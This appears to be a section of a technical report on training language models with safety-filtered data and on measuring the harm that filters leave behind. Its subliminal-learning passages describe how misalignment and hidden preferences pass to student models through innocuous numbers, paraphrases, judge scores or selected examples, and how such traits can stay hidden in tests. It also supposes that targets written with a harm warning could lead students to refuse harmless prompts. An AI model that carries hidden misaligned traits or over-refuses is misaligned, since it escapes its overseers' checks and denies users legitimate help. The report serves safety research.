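Stricter filtering did not get rid of unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of the four judges had flagged and retrained the model, 13.6% of its output was still unsafe. Training on real photographs from the web that LlavaGuard had classified as safe resulted in 23.1% unsafe output.

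Friedrich and colleagues argue that missed pictures can't explain the remaining harm, because the 1.0% that a majority of the other judges flagged is far too little to produce such rates. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because in their own experiment 1.2% unsafe pictures raised the output rate by four points. The stricter filter is better evidence, since it discarded about a seventh of the collection and the rate fell by only three points. Unsafe pictures that all four judges missed may contribute, but the researchers' explanation that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture seems more likely.

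A language model has even more to combine, because it has usually read harmful text in pretraining, so perfectly clean safety targets would not guarantee an attack success rate of zero. Later training on clean data can also weaken the filter's effect. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four judges rated safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

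### Traits that no reader can see

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait by training on text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. The researchers instructed an author model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model, which started as a copy of the same model, trained on the numbers without seeing the instruction. Afterwards it named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Author models that the researchers had made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

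Suppose the instruction to love owls raises the probability that the author continues a certain sequence with 7 from 10% to 11%, and causes thousands of other equally small shifts. No reader would notice them, but training is sensitive to such shifts when they are consistent across thousands of sequences. Because the student began as a copy of the author, one easy way for it to reproduce them all might be to change as if it had received the instruction itself, and it would then favour owls too.

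Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that the instruction leaves a trace in the data. Let s* be the author's instruction, and suppose someone tries to predict the author's text with the same model under another instruction, s. The average loss is

loss(s) = H + KL(model with s* ‖ model with s)

H measures the randomness of the author's text and does not depend on s. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when s is the author's real instruction. Hu and colleagues built a search method on this idea. Given only numbers, it produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

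Numbers are very different from safety targets, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. GPT-4o-mini scored how faithful each paraphrase was to the original. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words connected to the animal. They then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases written without that instruction.

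In a second experiment, the author had to paraphrase insults to its favourite animal, for example that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the animal than the comparison student did.

| Author's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
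| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The insults made no consistent difference, so the preference must have been passed on through the wording, not the content. Simply mentioning dolphins wasn't the cause either, because the same insults had no significant effect when the author with no favourite paraphrased them. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, but no person checked them systematically, so slight differences in meaning could have contributed.

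A harm judge checks the content of responses, so it is poorly suited to finding traits that the content doesn't express, and its approval is no evidence that they are absent.

### Traits that travel through a judge's scores

A judge model can pass on a preference to a student model without writing any of the student's training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026), the students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student that had been instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to write the lists that scored highest among its eight attempts.

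Kim and Choi ran each experiment twice from the same starting point, with judges that favoured different animals, and compared the resulting students. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two of which failed a preliminary check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students' preferences differed in the same direction as their judges', after a correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the score on which the two judges differed, which is strong evidence that the preferences passed to the students through the scores.

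The effects were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. For a student equally likely to say either name, this would raise the probability of one from 50% to about 52%. In most cases the students' actual answers did not detectably change.

Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The judges that favored rude or harsh answers shifted the choices implied by a Qwen student's probabilities by up to one percentage point, although the student wrote only meaningless syllables or numbers in training. In two of the 12 combinations, the student moved away from the kind of answer the judge favored.

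These judges scored how probable the text was, not whether it was harmful. An ordinary safety judge gives a cruder verdict, and no one has shown that such verdicts can transmit a hidden preference. But selecting which examples to keep can also transmit a trait. Hu and colleagues used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 pairs of responses from 740,000 existing ones. They kept the pairs for which instructing the model to be evil, or to flatter the user, most increased its preference for the chosen response. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet training on them strengthened the trait in all five student models, including four unrelated to OLMo-2-1B.

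That selection kept about 3% of the data and deliberately selected for the trait. When a harm filter accepts most drafts, its judge's incidental preferences affect the data far less. They have more effect in best-of-N, because it keeps only the top draft of many.

### When hidden traits don't spread

Subliminal learning is most reliable when the author and the student start from the same model. Kim and Choi detected no effect when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger, eight-billion-parameter model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between models to model-specific components of the trait. It also reports that preferences for some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, did not transfer even under favourable conditions. A developer whose author and student come from different families runs a smaller risk, though Hu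 and colleagues' selected pairs show that unrelated students aren't always safe.

The effect also depends on the training method. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt.

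This fragility is not a dependable defence. Hu and colleagues' number data barely affected Llama students until the researchers added a few meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained a different part of the model. A trait can also stay hidden in a test. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations. In each generation, a fresh copy of the same model trained on the previous generation's numbers. The share of responses that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the model that wrote the first numbers to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its hidden states still showed the preference. The researchers chose the starting models for two of the three chains because more of their output survived the filter, so the rates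 may not be typical.

Nearly all of these traits are harmless. Researchers test preferences for animals because they are easy to count, and it isn't clear how well the results predict the spread of a willingness to help with crimes. The trained model may also pick up a different trait from the one held by the model that wrote the data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for similar animals, colours or cities rose too, often by more than the preference that the writing model had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that preferences learned from numbers can affect the pictures that a model generates.

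An author can only pass on traits it has, so a well-behaved author may have nothing bad to transmit. A student that writes its own targets with no special instructions has nothing new to learn from them in this way. The risk is greater when the author has a temporary instruction or a different disposition from the student. In *ThinkSafe*, for example, a copy of the student is told that the prompt is harmful before it writes the targets. The student could plausibly absorb some of that suspicion and start to refuse harmless prompts. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses an author with no safety training, so its responses could in principle carry a general willingness to comply even if each one is safe. No one has tested either possibility.

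### One author or several

A developer might hope to avoid one model's faults by training on answers from several. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with ordinary questions from the Dolly dataset. They trained Llama-3.1 student models with 8 or 70 billion parameters on answers from either a single Llama model or four models from different families. They sent the students harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-70B scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm and for quality, and a response counted as dangerous if it scored at least 4 on both.

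The result depended on the size of the models that wrote the training answers. Training on answers from several small models was safer than training on answers from one. The 8B student trained on a single model's answers produced 36.3% of all the dangerous responses from the four versions of that student, where an equal share would be 25%. The 70B student gave fewer dangerous responses when a single medium model wrote the answers than when a single small one did, but when several models wrote them, it gave more as those models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but did not test, that large models each have a consistent approach to safety and that mixing their answers gives the student conflicting signals.

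These results are weak evidence about safety data because the training answers were not responses to harmful requests, all the students were Llama models, and the judge had also written some of the answers. Answers from several authors might conflict much less if the authors followed the same written policy.

Using several author models should somewhat reduce the transfer of hidden traits. When Hu and colleagues mixed unrelated numbers into those written by an animal-loving author, the student's preference weakened. If one of four authors has a bad trait, only a quarter of the targets carry it. But a developer who uses four authors is also more likely to include one with a bad trait.

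## Measuring the harm that remains

The judge that filtered a dataset has already accepted every response left in it, so a developer needs labels from people or other judge models to measure the remaining harm.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of targets. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful targets were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n when a sample of n targets contains no harmful ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 targets, none of them harmful. A single harmful target among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

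These limits assume that the readers always recognise harm. If they miss a fifth of it, finding none in a sample of 300 only puts the rate below about 1.25%.

A clean sample is also weak evidence about the hardest prompts. In the earlier estimate from Gupta and colleagues' jailbreak data, 5% of the prompts accounted for more than half of the harmful targets. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of those prompts, and finding no harmful targets among 15 is compatible with a harmful rate of up to 18% on such prompts.

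A developer can use the log of a regeneration loop to decide which targets to check more closely. In the earlier 1,000-prompt example with unlimited retries, 86.5% of targets passed on the first attempt, and 2.6% of those were harmful. Of the 13.5% that needed at least one retry, 45% were harmful. In a much larger dataset with the same proportions, a random sample of 300 would contain about 40 retried targets. The developer would do better to read 100 retried targets and 200 that passed the first time.

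If the readers find 45 harmful targets among the 100 and 5 among the 200, the estimate weights each group by its share of the dataset:

0.135 × 45% + 0.865 × 2.5% = 8.2%

Dividing 50 by 300 would give 16.7%, about twice the right answer, because the sample deliberately over-represents retried targets. With the weights, these 300 readings give an estimate about as precise as 550 random ones would.

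### Correcting a second judge's flag rate

A second judge can label the whole dataset, but its flags include false alarms and leave out misses. Let r be the residual harm, m the second judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of targets it flags is

flag rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Solving for r gives

r = (flag rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It is a standard way to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The table applies it to a second judge that flags 6% of targets.

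| Miss rate (m) | False-alarm rate (f) | Estimated residual harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 3.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | −1.4% |

Lowering f by two percentage points triples the estimate, and raising it by two makes the estimate negative, which is impossible. Doubling m changes the estimate much less. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in f can be as large as the rate of harm.

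The developer has to measure m and f on human-labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

variance = [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/N + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² m(1 − m)/n₁] / (1 − m − f)²

where N is the number of targets the second judge labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful examples that people label. With N = 10,000, n₀ = 500 and n₁ = 100, the 1.3% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the uncertainty in f.

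If people instead used those 600 labels to check accepted targets directly, the margin would be about 0.9 points, so the second judge has made the estimate worse. By the same formula, if people label a random sample and the second judge labels unlimited data, a judge with m = 0.2 and f = 0.05 reduces the number of human labels needed only when more than about one target in eight is harmful. At that rate, the filter itself is a bigger problem than the measurement.

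In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar condition for testing whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their test widens its safety margin when there are few human labels, which keeps the risk of passing an unsafe model near 5%. They tried it on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to prompts from a safety dataset. With a reliable judge, the test was much better than human labels alone at recognising a model that met the limit, but with weaker judges it could do worse. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, and they warn that the approximations may not hold when failures are rare.

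Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to combine the two kinds of label. People read a random sample of accepted targets, and the second judge labels both that sample and the full dataset. The estimate is

human rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in full dataset − flag rate in sample)

Suppose people find 2% of the sample harmful, and the judge flags 7% of the sample but only 6% of the dataset. The sample is probably slightly more harmful than the dataset, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate falls to 1.8%. The developer chooses λ to reduce the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is essentially that of the human audit alone. Feng and colleagues found that this method usually beat their own. When harm is rare, though, the method saves few human labels. At the rates in the first row of the table, it saves about one in eight.

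The correction fails completely if the second judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a food-ordering assistant that passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. A check like this has m = 1 and f = 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the model's notes or scores. Planting some known harmful responses among the drafts would expose a fault like that in a safety filter.

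### Error rates after filtering

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful items changes, as long as m and f stay the same. Filtering is likely to change both. The harmful targets that remain are the ones the first judge missed, so a second judge with similar weaknesses will miss a larger share of them than of harmful text in general.

The earlier pair of judges each miss 20% of harmful drafts, but they share a blind spot, so the second misses 77% of the harmful drafts that the first misses. If 8.4% of the accepted targets are harmful and f is still 0.05, the second judge flags 6.5% of all accepted targets. A developer who put m = 0.2 into the formula would estimate a residual harm of 2% instead of 8.4%.

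The false-alarm rate probably falls too, because the first judge has already rejected many of the harmless drafts that look harmful. If f drops to 0.03 and the developer still uses 0.05, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Both changes make the developer underestimate the harm left in the dataset.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the text. The formula's denominator, 1 − m − f, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both gave a confident but wrong ranking.

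The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the accepted targets and to measure m and f on that sample. But those labels already give a direct estimate of residual harm, so the second judge can add only a little precision. Measuring error rates precisely also takes many examples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two experimental conditions using error rates measured on 48 examples from each, and the resulting interval ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

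### Panels of judges

A panel replaces the second judge with a vote. *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which tested models that answer from retrieved documents, counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three classifiers flagged it. If three judges each missed 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, and their errors were independent, a two-of-three vote would miss 10.4% and wrongly flag 0.7%. The drop in false alarms is especially useful for estimating a low rate of harmful responses.

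The classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had different weaknesses, as these flag rates show:

| Topic of the request | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, and the vote made up for most of those misses. But a response about fraud usually counted as unsafe only if both of the other judges flagged it. The researchers also found responses that the judges had cleared but probably should have flagged, often about non-violent crimes. The vote therefore also misses some unsafe responses, and the researchers did not measure how often.

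Judges that make the same mistakes contribute less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

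where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring it above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the others. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

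Some of those errors may be matters of opinion, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel provided only as much evidence as 2.7 independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less extreme result on other tasks, where ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

A panel is still useful for deciding which targets people should read. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was split. A developer could have people read a large share of the targets the judges disagree on and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the results as before.

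### Learning from a few clean labels

The methods so far use one miss rate and one false-alarm rate for the whole dataset. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates both rates separately for each item. It uses many unreliable labels and a few clean ones to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning.

For each item x, a small network predicts m(x) and f(x), the chances that its label is wrong in either direction. The method then replaces the label, which is 1 or 0, with

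(label − f(x)) / (1 − m(x) − f(x))

This applies the correction from the second judge to one item at a time. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.05, a flagged item gets 1.27 and an unflagged one gets −0.07. These values aren't probabilities, but if 6% of items are flagged, they average 1.3%, as in the first row of the earlier table. The network learns by making the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar text. The reward model then trains with a loss adjusted for the predicted errors.

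Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets and kept 5% of the training labels clean. The table shows the results for one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF. R² measures how well the reward model predicts the clean test labels, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the safety score of Qwen3-8B on HarmBench after reinforcement learning with each reward model.

| Method | R² | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
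| No correction | 0.652 | 0.665 |
| Best rival method | 0.771 | 0.749 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 |

A version that used the same error rate for every item reached an R² of only 0.689, so most of the gain came from letting the rate vary between items. That fits the evidence that judges do much worse on some prompts than on others.

However, Pan and colleagues created the errors artificially, by flipping correct labels at random with probabilities based on another model's scores. Real judges can miss a whole type of harm, and a small clean sample may contain no examples of it. The "clean" labels were also just the dataset's own labels. CleanRM is a promising way to train on unreliable labels, but Pan and colleagues did not test it for measuring residual harm. A developer who has the clean labels can also use them for a direct audit.

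### Errors in human labels

All of these methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers, crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. Random labels in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time. The crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

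False alarms by human readers matter most when harm is rare. If 1% of targets are harmful and readers wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, they will report a rate of about 3%. A second person can correct this with little work, because a sample of 300 would contain only about nine flagged targets to check. Finding the harm that readers overlooked takes more work, because someone has to reread the unflagged targets.

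Published safety data contains some glaring errors. In *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, Liu (2023) points to a conversation in Anthropic's data that was rated at the "rarely harmful" end of the scale, even though the assistant gives steps for making a Molotov cocktail.

Other labels are accurate but don't measure what the developer wants to know. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 responses that annotators had preferred in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and judged 43.7% harmful and 44.5% unhelpful, for instance because the model wrote nonsense or repeated the question. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. As with the relative labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotators had often picked the better of two bad responses.

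In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues used models to look for wrong preference labels in the same dataset. Their July audit covered the 8,552 pairs in the dataset's test set. They first measured how much showing a model a similar labelled pair changed the probability it gave to each human label. This flagged 450 pairs whose labels seemed inconsistent with those of similar pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 errors.

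The number of errors found depended heavily on the model. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how readily each model called a label wrong. Gemini also judged the human label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, so either nearly a fifth of the human labels are wrong or Gemini rejects correct labels too often.

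Song and colleagues offer some support for the corrections. Three other models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed. This evidence is limited because language models may share preferences that people do not have, and would then agree with Gemini even when the human label was right. Song and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

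The retraining experiment avoids part of the problem because one of its tests used the original human labels. Correcting the training data with Gemini raised a model's accuracy on that test from 68.45% to 68.96%. Deleting the suspicious pairs without using Gemini raised it to 68.79%. Gemini's corrections added only 0.17 percentage points more than deletion did, and each version was trained only once.

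The circularity is more serious when the aim is to measure the harm that remains after filtering. If a person labels an accepted target harmful and the developer uses the filtering judge to check that label, the judge will usually reject the label because it has already accepted the target. The measured harm will then fall towards zero. A different model can produce the same error wherever it misses the same harms as the judge.

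Models can still help by suggesting which human labels to check. A second person should then read those targets against the written policy without seeing the model's or the first reader's judgment. The second reader should also get a random sample of targets that the model and the first reader both called harmless, because only those can reveal harm that both missed.
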